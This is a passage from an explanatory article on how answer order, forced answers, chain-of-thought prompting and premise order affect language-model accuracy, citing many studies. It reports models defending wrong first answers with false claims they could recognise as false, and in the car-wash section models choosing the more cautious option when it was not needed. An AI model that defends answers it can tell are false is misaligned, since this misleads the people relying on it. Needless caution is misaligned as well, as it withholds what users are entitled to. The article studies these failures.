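| HotpotQA | 63.5% | 63.9% | 66.0% | 2.4 | 2.0 |

(The gains are in percentage points and don't always match the accuracies exactly because of rounding.)

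Weaker models gained far more on math. With a chain of thought, the median panel model scored 59 points higher than with forced answers on GSM8K and 44 points higher on MATH-500. Even the 675-billion-parameter Mistral model, which almost never reasoned in its requested answers on GSM8K, rose from 56% to 97% on that benchmark with a chain of thought.

On HotpotQA, by contrast, chain of thought's median gain over forced answers was only 0.7 points, and the mean was −1.3. Ye and Durrett's older models had scored 5 to 9 points higher on a harder version of HotpotQA when they explained before answering than when they explained afterward. Recent models can apparently combine facts from a few passages about as well without writing out their reasoning. Within BIG-Bench Hard, too, chain of thought's gain over forced answers was 18 points larger on symbolic tasks than on language tasks.

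Lei and colleagues ran a related test on four models by starting each reply with "The answer is" and an open box. A model could explain itself afterwards, but only the first boxed answer counted. Compared with running the same models with thinking off, this lowered accuracy from 84% to 75% on yes-or-no questions, from 78% to 60% on multiple choice and from 84% to 33% on open-ended math. Guessing helps much less on open-ended questions, and the models had also been reasoning nearly every time on those questions.

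Starting a model's reply for it removes the written reasoning, but it can also have other effects. The difference between forced answers and a chain of thought therefore isn't purely the effect of reasoning. Some models in that test left the box empty or never closed it, so part of the 51-point loss on math may come from the unusual format. In Ariel and colleagues' panel, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got 51% of the MATH-500 problems right with forced answers and 36% with requested ones, although it rarely reasoned in either case.

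### Estimating one gain from the other

If reasoning in the requested answers explains the gap between the two gains, it should be possible to calculate one gain from the other. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, F its accuracy with forced answers, R its accuracy with requested answers and w the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain of thought and short ones are as accurate as forced answers. Then

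R = w · C + (1 − w) · F

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w) · (C − F)

A model that reasons in 79% of its requested answers should keep only 21% of its gain. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, the predicted gain is 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points, and 3.4 is well within its confidence interval.

The formula is useful because counting long answers doesn't require an answer key. But its assumption is crude, since in the median model, long requested answers accounted for only about half of the difference between forced answers and chain of thought on MATH-500.

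Ariel and colleagues tested whether the correction could recover the ranking of models by their gain over requested answers. They counted how many pairs of panel models another measure ranked in a different order. BIG-Bench Hard appears twice, once with strict scoring and once with content scoring, because many models gave the right answer in the wrong format, which only content scoring accepts.

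| Questions | Pairs of models | Misordered by the gain over forced answers | Misordered by the corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 406 | 83 | 48 |
| MATH-500 | 406 | 84 | 24 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, strict scoring | 378 | 68 | 70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, content scoring | 378 | 85 | 47 |
| HotpotQA, content scoring | 406 | 84 | 88 |

The correction worked well on MATH-500 but removed less than half of the errors on GSM8K. It failed on HotpotQA, where many long answers are just long names and only 20% of the answers above 16 tokens contained reasoning. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens didn't help, because it missed most of the answers that contained reasoning.

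The uncorrected column also shows that the choice of direct answer decides, for about one pair of models in five, which model appears to gain more from chain of thought. By comparison, switching between two random prompt templates reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs on the first three sets of questions. Not all the reversals from changing the direct answer were between models with nearly equal gains. Of the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points whichever direct answer the researchers used, 50 changed order.

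This can lower accuracy for someone who uses published gains to choose models. The researchers imagined a team that can use chain of thought for only a third of its models and will request direct answers from the rest. On MATH-500, picking models by their gains over forced answers lost the team 13 points of accuracy per chosen model compared with picking them by their gains over requested answers. A team that doesn't know how it will ask for direct answers can test half its questions with forced answers and half with requested ones, which reduced the worst-case loss on all four sets.

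### Examples that show only answers

The same problem affects tests of few-shot prompts. Ariel and colleagues put five example questions before the test question, each followed by only its answer, and measured how this changed accuracy on GSM8K.

The five examples lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points with requested answers but raised it by 2.87 points with forced answers. In 181 of 406 pairs of models, or 45%, which model benefited more from the examples depended on the measurement used.

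The examples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning. The share of long requested answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, with a drop in 28 of the 29 models. A model that sees five bare answers tends to write a bare answer too, so it loses the benefit of the reasoning it would otherwise have written. With forced answers, there was no reasoning to lose, and the examples helped a little. The models whose share of long answers fell the most were also more likely to show a benefit in one test and harm in the other, but that correlation was moderate (0.44) and uncertain (95% interval 0.06 to 0.75).

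The examples make results worse when someone asks for direct answers to arithmetic problems, but that doesn't mean models can't learn anything from them.

The distortion was different on BIG-Bench Hard. The examples appeared to raise accuracy by 21.72 points with requested answers and by 5.65 points with forced ones. Most of the larger gain came from formatting, as the share of answers in the required format rose from 56% to 99%. Content scoring, which also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, reduced the gain with requested answers to 1.42 points. The two measurements ordered 99 of 378 pairs of models differently.

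In 2022, Wei and colleagues compared examples that included worked solutions with examples that showed only answers. If the answer-only examples suppressed reasoning in LaMDA as they did in newer models, the control group's answers contained little reasoning, and the comparison was probably fair.

### Is prompting for reasoning losing its value?

Reports disagree about which models benefit from a chain-of-thought prompt. Wei and colleagues expected large models to benefit most. According to Ariel and colleagues, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that the prompt helped models that don't reason by default, particularly older or smaller ones, and did almost nothing for dedicated reasoning models.

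That finding is based on requested answers, meaning that Meincke and colleagues either asked for the answer alone or gave no instruction about reasoning. A model that reasons anyway in those conditions has less to gain from a prompt that tells it to. Ariel and colleagues found that comparing against requested answers hides a benefit to stronger models. On MATH-500, panel models that were 10 points more accurate when forced to answer at once gained about 11 points more from chain of thought. When the gain was measured against requested answers instead, it barely changed with accuracy.

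The instruction to think step by step can therefore lose value while the reasoning itself remains useful. Adding the instruction to a prompt for Qwen4-Max gains 2.7 points, which may not justify the longer replies. But 16.0 points is the better estimate of how much the model benefits from reasoning before it answers.

Some of the decline is real, at least on problems this easy. Qwen4-Max gained much less from chain of thought than the median panel model did, because it already got 84% of the sampled MATH-500 problems right when forced to answer in 16 tokens. Chain of thought reduced its share of wrong answers from 16.1% to 1.1%, which was nearly all the improvement possible. Harder problems would presumably leave more room for reasoning to help.

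Ariel and colleagues didn't repeat the 2025 tests with forced answers, so they can't tell how much of the reported decline comes from reasoning in the control group. They also tested only one commercial model. The small benefit for dedicated reasoning models is expected, since these models reason anyway.

The flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, and this is becoming normal. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol among the models that reject a reasoning effort of "none". Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as models whose thinking can't be turned off, though it can still be turned off at most effort levels on the smaller Haiku 5.5. Thinking also can't be turned off on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and Google's *Gemini thinking* lists "low" as the lowest setting for the newer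 Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Researchers can't always force a model to answer at once. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 also rejects requests in which the user has written the start of the reply. Outside researchers can ask it for an immediate answer, but they can't stop it from thinking first.

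## Wrong first answers that the model then defends

In 2024, chatbots answered at once without being forced to. That July, viewers of a Chinese singing contest argued over whether 13.8% of the vote was more than 13.11%, and some of them asked AI models. A shorter version of the question, whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, then spread on social media. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) lists GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that answered 9.11. According to Zhang Zhouxiang's *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present* (2024), eight of 12 popular models got it wrong.

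The models apparently made this mistake by comparing 11 with 9 instead of 0.11 with 0.9, which would be right for software, where version 9.11 comes after version 9.9. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reported that ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi got the answer right once users added "in terms of numerical value". The ambiguity of the question therefore explains part of the error.

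In *Order Matters in Hallucination*, Xie (2024) noticed that every wrong reply gave its answer in the first sentence and its reasons afterwards. Claude answered the ordinary version of the question correctly, but answered wrongly when Xie told it to put the answer first.

An autoregressive model explains an answer by continuing a text that already contains it. In most published text, an explanation supports the claim that comes before it, so the likeliest continuation of "9.11 is bigger" is an argument that 9.11 is bigger. In the notation used earlier, a reasoning-first model draws its reasoning r from p(r | q), while an answer-first model draws it from p(r | q, a). For an ideal predictor, Bayes' rule connects the two:

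p(r | q, a) = p(r | q) · p(a | q, r) / p(a | q)

Once the answer is in the text, the model is more likely to produce reasoning that leads to it. Suppose a model would reason correctly about 9.11 in 90% of cases. Correct reasoning leads it to the wrong answer 1% of the time, and faulty reasoning does so 95% of the time. If the wrong answer is already in the text, the chance that the explanation is faulty is 0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 91%, compared with the usual 10%.

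### False claims in support of a wrong answer

A model might write a bad explanation because it doesn't know any better. To find out, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is a given number prime? Every number in the set was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes.
- Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The right answer was always no.
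- Given a list of 12 one-way flights, is there a route from one city to another? Again, the right answer was always no.

A model that answers one of these questions wrongly has to support its answer with a specific false claim, such as one about a factor, a senator or a flight, which the researchers can check. They also expected the questions to need more consecutive steps than a transformer can do while generating a single token.

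The models rarely reasoned before answering. GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.40% of the time. When asked whether 9677 is prime, for example, GPT-4 wrongly said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. Yet in a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 isn't a factor of 9677.

The researchers repeated this check for all the wrong answers. The recognition rate is the share of false supporting claims that the same model rejected when given them separately.

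| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: recognition rate | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: recognition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

(For ChatGPT's senators, the paper's own count is 98 out of 153, which is 64.1% and not 68.6%.)

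A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. When a model gives a wrong first answer and then defends it, Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, because the early error leads to further errors that the model wouldn't otherwise make.

The error rates are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because every question in a set has the same right answer. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so a model that can't work out whether a number is prime does best to guess no, but this test uses only primes and counts every such guess as an error. When the researchers reran the test in March 2024, GPT-4 got 494 of the 500 primes wrong, which looks more like a habit of answering no. The same habit could inflate the rates at which models recognized their own errors, since the right answer to a question like "Is 10733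 divisible by 3?" is also no. But it can't explain everything, because ChatGPT rejected only 37% of its own false factors.

The better evidence comes from adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions. GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9% and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%, and both models got every senator question right. The models evidently contained the information needed but didn't use it when they answered first. The instruction changes the whole reply, though, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the first word. A cleaner test would write "Yes" or "No" into the reply and compare the explanations that follow.

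The instruction is also less reliable than those results suggest. In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues added LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open-weight model. It recognised 94% of its false claims, but its error rate was 67% with or without the instruction. The researchers also combined three questions into one, for example by asking about three states at once. Even with the instruction, GPT-4 then got 57% of the questions wrong and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, got 60% wrong. In these replies, the researchers found that the models had again committed to answers too early.

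Changing how the software picks tokens didn't help either. Beam search keeps several candidate texts going at once (10 in this test), so in principle it can drop one that starts badly. LLaMA made fewer errors on primes with beam search but more on senators, and its average didn't change.

Errors can also snowball when a model reasons first, because a false step stays in the text just as a false answer does. In one chain of thought about flights, ChatGPT listed a flight that didn't exist and used it in the next step. Of the 58 errors that GPT-4 still made with the step-by-step instruction, it identified the false claim as false in 55. But it had made 1,251 errors without the instruction, so the instruction still greatly reduced the total number of snowballed claims.

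Researchers also use the term for errors that pass from one AI agent to another. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the false facts planted at the first stage of a four-agent financial analysis, but only 50.9% at the last, after other agents had worked them into calculations and prose.

### The same questions in both orders

Xie turned the observation about 9.11 into a benchmark. Each model answers every multiple-choice question twice, once when told to give the correct option in the first sentence and then the logic, and once when told to give the logic first. The score is the share of questions on which the two answers match.

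Besides MMLU, Xie used the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, and 1,000 questions from LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy with reasoning first, then with the answer first.

| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70b | 82.1 / 76.4 | 65.6 / 69.0 | 65.5 / 68.0 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 76.9 / 71.4 | 73.4 / 71.8 | 62.2 / 60.4 |
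| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 86.0 / 83.8 | 82.6 / 83.4 | 72.4 / 72.5 |

GPT-4o-mini also scored slightly lower with the reasoning first on TruthfulQA (61.3% against 63.6%) and LogiQA (61.2% against 62.7%). Putting the reasoning first lowered accuracy in six of the eight comparisons on these two sets, though never by much. Judging by the number of questions and how often the two orders disagreed, the gains of Llama and Gemini on MMLU are far too large to be chance, but none of the losses is clearly too large to be chance.

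Xie also asked the questions with no instruction about order. On MMLU, Llama then scored 81.4% and Claude 86.2%, about the same as when they were asked to reason first. So asking for the answer first lowered these two models' scores, and asking for the reasoning first barely raised them. They may have been reasoning by default, as many models do. Gemini scored 71.7%, close to its answer-first result, and was the only one of the three to benefit clearly from being asked to reason first.

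Xie suggests that answering first works better for common sense and factual knowledge, and reasoning first for problems that need several steps. One TruthfulQA question asks when you should watch out for vampires. With the answer first, Claude correctly picked the option that you shouldn't, because vampires aren't real. With the reasoning first, it began by noting that vampires are fictional, went on to what "traditional vampire lore" has to say about darkness and the full moon, and concluded that you should watch out for them at night. (The paper's appendix prints the two prompts under each other's headings, but the replies show which is which.)

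Another question was whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. This time Claude got it wrong when it answered first. It said no, then mentioned that the Nigerian writer Wole Soyinka won the literature prize in 1986, and defended its answer by arguing that he won as an individual and not for his country. When it reasoned first, it mentioned Soyinka before choosing an answer, then said yes.

The answers to both questions depend on how you read them, as with the 9.11 question. Claude had the relevant fact in all four replies. The order affected which reading it adopted, and there is no general reason to expect the later reading to be better.

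The benchmark is harder to interpret. Agreement between the two orders ranged from 66% for Gemini on LogiQA to 90% for Claude on a set of jokes about film and artist names. Xie found that more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, but this is partly automatic, because two right answers always agree. The correlations are also weak evidence because they come from only four models. There was no control in which a model answered twice in the same order, so some of the disagreement may be random variation.

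When the two orders produce different answers, Xie proposes a "reflexive" prompt, which gives the model the original question and both of its replies and asks it to review them and give a final answer. When Llama's two answers to an MMLU question differed, the reflexive prompt led to the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the better of the two orders. When both replies contained the same mistake, the model almost never corrected it.

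Averaged across all four models and four question sets, the reflexive prompt was 1.7 percentage points more accurate than simply asking the question. But it takes three calls to the model instead of one, and a plain vote among the ordinary, answer-first and reasoning-first replies gained 1.6 points with the same number of calls. The review therefore probably adds very little beyond the benefit of having several attempts.

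### The car wash problem

In February 2026, a new question of this kind spread on social media. You want to wash your car, and the car wash is 50 meters away. Should you walk or drive? You have to drive, because the car needs to be there, but the four chatbots in the original post all recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later test of 53 models, in which only five were right every time.

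Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, ran two small studies of the problem with the distance set to 100 meters. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) compared Claude's answers without a system prompt and with five different ones. A system prompt is standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question. One of the five, about ten lines long, told the model to work through four steps in order: the situation, the task, the action that achieves it, and the result.

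The follow-up, Jo's *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same four steps inside the interview tool's real prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. These are the main results from both studies.

| Prompt | Model | Replies that recommended driving |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Facts about the user and the parked car | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 20 |
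| Four steps, short prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 of 20 |
| Four steps, short prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
| Four steps, interview prompt, first user profile | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 |
| Four steps, interview prompt, second user profile | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 20 |

Jo blames the collapse on instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which supposedly made the model state its conclusion before going through the steps. One reply, from a separate manual test and not the scored runs, closely fits this explanation. It opened with "Short answer: Walk.", went through the four steps, stated that the car has to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

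The scored runs fit the explanation less well. If the model had reasoned correctly but too late, its replies should have mentioned somewhere that the car has to be at the car wash. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies did. With the second, seven replies mentioned it, but only two of those correctly recommended driving. Four others recommended driving without mentioning it.

The two prompts also differ in much more than order. The long one has the model play a job candidate, includes strict rules about quoting numbers, and limits most answers to 30 to 60 words. Four steps hardly fit into 30 words. The full line, "Lead with specifics, not generalities", is a request to be concrete and not clearly a request to put the conclusion first. Jo didn't test the prompt with only that line removed, so the drop from 100% to between 0% and 30% can't be attributed to order.

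The short prompt also tests more than order, because asking what needs to be accomplished is a useful hint for this particular question. In the first study, all 17 successful replies described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three failures described it in terms of the person.

Jo also asked the models that had failed how walking would get the car washed. Without a system prompt, they corrected 19 of 20 wrong answers. With the four steps in the prompt, they corrected two of three, and when the prompt also included the facts about the user, they didn't correct the only wrong answer. Jo concludes that a structured argument is harder to take back. This is plausible for the same reason as snowballing, but four initial failures are far too few to establish it.

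The main weakness is that both studies use one question and one family of models. Twenty failures out of 20 still allow a true success rate of up to about 17%. More runs would narrow that range, but only for the car wash question. Testing whether reasoning first helps with hidden requirements in general requires many different questions.

### What newer models get wrong

A test also needs questions where the requirement doesn't apply, because a model might recommend driving whether or not the car has to be there. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of short scenarios that differ in one fact, similar to going to the car wash for a wash or for a gift card. They tested ten models seven times on each version. Every reply had to begin with the chosen option, so any reasoning before the choice had to be hidden.

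Claude Opus 4.6 chose the more demanding option every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't. GPT-5.4 chose it 92% of the time when it was necessary and 31% when it wasn't, compared with 96% and 10% for human raters. All ten models made more errors of excessive caution than of the car-wash type, and a test that only includes the car-wash type would not detect the excessive caution.

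Prompts that seem to solve the problem may just make models more cautious. One such prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a set of questions with hidden requirements, but it didn't make the model better at telling the two versions of a scenario apart. Only one of 12 such comparisons, with three prompts and four models, showed an improvement. Jo's short prompt hasn't been tested this way.

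In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with numbers added that made them look like calculation problems. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it pointed out the problem and declined the task only 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. The researchers deliberately kept questions that had fooled a strong model, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

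Some replies mentioned the problem and carried out the task anyway. When Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact on its own, each model got more than 90% right. These rates are similar to the recognition rates of 2023, although this test was easier because the models had already noticed the problem once.

The 2023 and 2024 results come from older models. Zhang and colleagues last reran their tests in March 2024, and all of Xie's models date from that year. Jo's follow-up tested Claude with its thinking mode off. The current flagships reason before their visible reply, so an opening "No" or "Walk" is no longer the first thing they write, which should prevent the simplest kind of snowballing. Neither of the two larger 2026 studies includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and neither isolates the effect of order.

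Wu and colleagues compared three ways of getting a model to check a task before starting it. All three helped both models they tried. A general instruction to first verify that the task was possible worked best. Requiring an explicit verdict on whether it was possible before continuing worked least well. The researchers suspect that the models sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and then continued regardless.

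## Listing the facts of a short problem before solving it

A model can hardly overlook a fact in a problem of a few sentences, as it might in a long document. But people don't always state facts in the order the solution needs them. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measured the effect of order by giving models the same logic problems with the rules arranged differently. They always asked for a step-by-step proof, so the reasoning came first and only the order of the input changed.

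### The same rules in three orders

Each problem gives some facts ("Alice is riff"), some rules ("If kere and wope, then fum"), and a statement about Alice to prove. The words are invented, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The proofs need 4 to 12 rules, with 200 problems for each number of rules. The conclusion always follows from the premises (the given facts and rules), and a proof counts as correct only if every step is valid.

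In forward order, the rules appear in the sequence the proof uses them. Backward order is the reverse. The shuffled score below is an average over three degrees of shuffling. Some versions add 5 or 10 distracting rules, which the proof doesn't need.

With only four rules to apply and no distractions, GPT-4-turbo got about 99% right in any order, but with 12 rules the order made a large difference.

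| Model | Distracting rules | Forward | Backward | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 96.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 80.5% | 72.5% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 10 | 57.5% | 46.5% | 40.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 0 | 88.0% | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 5 | 64.0% | 32.5% | 38.2% |
| PaLM 2-L | 10 | 36.5% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 30.0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0 | 16.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

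All four models did best with the forward order. Chen and colleagues write that distracting rules magnify the effect. As the number of distracting rules rose from 0 to 5 to 10, the loss from shuffling, as a share of forward accuracy, grew from 16% to 29% to 30% for GPT-4-turbo and from 24% to 40% to 50% for PaLM 2-L. But in percentage points, both models lost the most with 5 distracting rules (23 and 26 points), and PaLM 2-L lost less with 10 than with none (18.3 points against 21.5).

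The researchers also tested whether PaLM 2-L was just failing to use rules in certain parts of the list. Moving the relevant rules to the beginning, middle or end changed its accuracy by at most 3.5 points, while shuffling them lowered it by 15 to 23 points.

### Why the order of the proof is easiest

Attention lets a model look back at any earlier rule, so it can still reach every rule in a shuffled list, but finding the right one takes more searching. Suppose someone goes down a list of 12 rules that form a simple chain, applies each rule whose condition is already met, and then starts again from the top. If the rules are listed in the order the proof uses them, one pass is enough. In reverse order, each pass adds only one conclusion, so the proof takes 12 passes. A random order takes 6.5 passes on average.

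The models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared, as if trying to finish in one pass. When the next rule didn't apply yet, they often made up the missing fact. PaLM 2-L did this in 8.5% of the forward problems and 30% of the backward ones (with 12 rules and no distractions). GPT-3.5-turbo was more likely to wrongly declare the conclusion unprovable, which it did in 24.5% of the forward problems and at least half of the shuffled ones.

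GPT-4-turbo did better with backward rules than with shuffled ones. That may be because a model can also build a proof by starting from the conclusion, finding a rule that would establish it, and working back to the facts. This method needs only one pass through a backward list.

Processing text from left to right may also contribute. When a model processes "If B, then C", it can use an earlier "If A, then B" but not a later one, because later tokens are masked. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the printed example, the facts come after all the rules, so the model can't conclude anything about Alice while reading the rules, whatever their order. Chen and colleagues suggest the left-to-right design and the training data as possible causes, but they didn't test either.

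### Reordered school problems

The same researchers built R-GSM from 220 GSM8K problems of five to eight sentences. They left the question at the end and rearranged the other sentences, with small edits for grammar. They had to check by hand that the answer stayed the same, because sentence order can affect meaning in ordinary language. *DIMSUM* (2025), for instance, discusses how swapping two sentences can change whom "he" refers to.

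| Model | Original order | Reordered | Solved only in original order | Solved only when reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

(The last two columns are numbers of problems, calculated from the published percentages.)

These losses probably overstate the harm from an ordinary rearrangement. To speed up the rewriting, the researchers had a program try different orders until a model failed, and they could use that order if the correct answer stayed the same. Gemini also solved 20 problems only after they were rearranged, so some of the changes may reflect general instability rather than an advantage of the original order.

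The most common identifiable error was to ignore the order of events in time, which accounted for 45% of GPT-4-turbo's errors.

### One shuffled problem by hand

All four models solved one R-GSM problem in its original order and failed when it was reordered. These are its facts, in the order of the reordered text:

1. Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills.
2. Once home, he spends half of the remaining bills.
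3. He then triples his money.
4. He changes all of it into $5 bills.
5. He lost 10 bills on the way home.

The question is how many $5 bills he has.

The model's wrong answer in the paper is 290. The model followed the text, so it had Thomas spend 25 of his 50 bills, triple the remaining $500 to $1,500, and change that into 300 bills. It subtracted the 10 lost bills last, so it counted them as $5 bills.

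Listing the facts doesn't prevent this mistake, because the list has the same misleading order as the text. The list also needs to show when each event happened. Thomas lost the bills before he got home, so the fifth fact belongs between the first and the second. The word "remaining" in the second fact is another clue that some bills were already gone.

The remaining steps are simple arithmetic. Thomas starts with 1,000 / 20 = 50 bills and loses 10, which leaves 40. He spends half of those and has 20 bills left, or $400. Tripling that gives $1,200, which is 1,200 / 5 = 240 five-dollar bills.

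### Asking for the variables first

In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to improve on "Let's think step by step" with a longer instruction. In the basic version, they told the model to understand the problem, make a plan and carry it out. In the full version, PS+, they also told it to extract the relevant variables and their numerals, calculate intermediate results and take care with the arithmetic.

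On six sets of math problems, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 averaged 70.4% with the step-by-step prompt, 72.9% with the basic version and 76.7% with PS+. Accuracy was at least 5 points higher with PS+ than with the step-by-step prompt on every set except GSM8K, where it rose from 56.4% to 59.3%.

The researchers also sorted the errors on 100 GSM8K problems.

| Type of error | Step by step | Plan only | PS+ |
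|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Calculation | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Misunderstanding of the problem | 27 | 26 | 27 |

The drop in missing steps fits the purpose of the prompt, but it was a drop of five problems, and calculation errors fell by two. Misunderstandings were the largest group and didn't decrease at all. Putting Thomas's loss in the wrong place would presumably count as a misunderstanding.

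PS+ changes several things at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of extraction. Comparing shorter instructions is more informative. SVAMP, the second set in this table, contains simpler word problems.

| Instruction | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 56.4% | 69.9% |
| Extract variables and numerals, then solve step by step | 50.5% | 69.5% |
| Extract them, calculate intermediate variables, then solve | 54.8% | 70.8% |
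| Make a plan, then carry it out | 58.2% | 72.0% |
| PS+ (all of these, with a reminder to calculate correctly) | 59.3% | 75.7% |

Extraction without a plan lowered accuracy on GSM8K by almost 6 points, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the missing plan. This may be because a list of numbers leaves out how they are related, as in the problem worked by hand. Extraction may still be useful as part of a plan, but no row of the table adds only extraction to the planning prompt, so we don't know how much it contributes to the gain from PS+.

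The reported gains may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several wordings of PS+ on each set of problems, and the main results for GSM8K and AQuA (a set of algebra questions) use the best-scoring wording. On AQuA, very similar wordings scored between 42.9% and 46.0%.

Newer models don't reliably benefit from listing the facts first. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models GSM8K problems in Hindi and Malayalam. Plan-and-Solve did worse than step-by-step prompting in most cases. For example, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in Hindi was 84.0% with step-by-step prompting and 77.6% with Plan-and-Solve. However, replies were limited to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer solutions.

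### One irrelevant sentence

Listing the facts might help more when some of them don't matter. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence, in many variations, to each of 100 fairly easy GSM8K problems. In one problem, Maria buys a bar of soap every two months, and the extra sentence describes what her neighbor buys every ten months.

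They tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompts and with least-to-most prompts, which have the model break the problem into smaller questions before solving it.

| Condition | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| One irrelevant sentence added | 72.4% | 77.5% |
| The same, with permission to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% | 80.6% |
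| The same, without that permission but with a majority vote of 20 replies | 88.1% | 93.4% |

With ordinary chain of thought, telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information restored only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Taking the majority answer from 20 replies per problem restored more. The model solved every variation of only 6 of the 100 problems, or 15 with the added instruction.

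Shi and colleagues didn't test a separate step in which the model first deletes what it doesn't need. Perfect deletion would give back the original problem, which the model got right 95% of the time, so the difficulty is recognising which sentence to delete. Chen and colleagues mention a method by Yan, Shen and colleagues (2023) that does this for logic problems. Before the model starts on the proof, the method connects the facts and rules in a graph, removes what the proof doesn't need and puts the rest in order. This improved results, but each kind of task needs its own version.

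### Reasoning models

Two papers tested GPT-5.4 on related problems, both with reasoning switched off and with reasoning set to high effort. *QMFOL* (2026) added irrelevant rules to logic problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) gave the model shuffled statements about the order of 4 to 1,024 people in a line, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether one person was in front of another.

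| Task | Reasoning off | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, no irrelevant rules | 68.1% | 98.1% |
| Logic, 20 irrelevant rules | 54.7% | 96.4% |
| Line of people, shuffled statements | 77.1% | 99.9% |

With reasoning, the irrelevant rules lowered GPT-5.4's score by less than 2 points, compared with more than 13 without it. Jiang and Zhai didn't test a forward order, but that order could have added at most 0.1 points to a score of 99.9%, so shuffling did almost no harm on this task. Unlike Chen and colleagues' proofs, which require every step, this task has a shortcut. Every question is about the first and last person in the line, and a single statement about either of them is enough to answer it.

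Jiang and Zhai also found that shuffling the statements again changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Two random orders should be equally difficult on average, so this result isn't evidence that order no longer matters.

Reasoning doesn't remove every effect of presentation either. In a separate test with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort got 94.0% right with the original statements. When about half of them were the other way round ("Bob is behind Amy") and in a new order, it got 65.0%.

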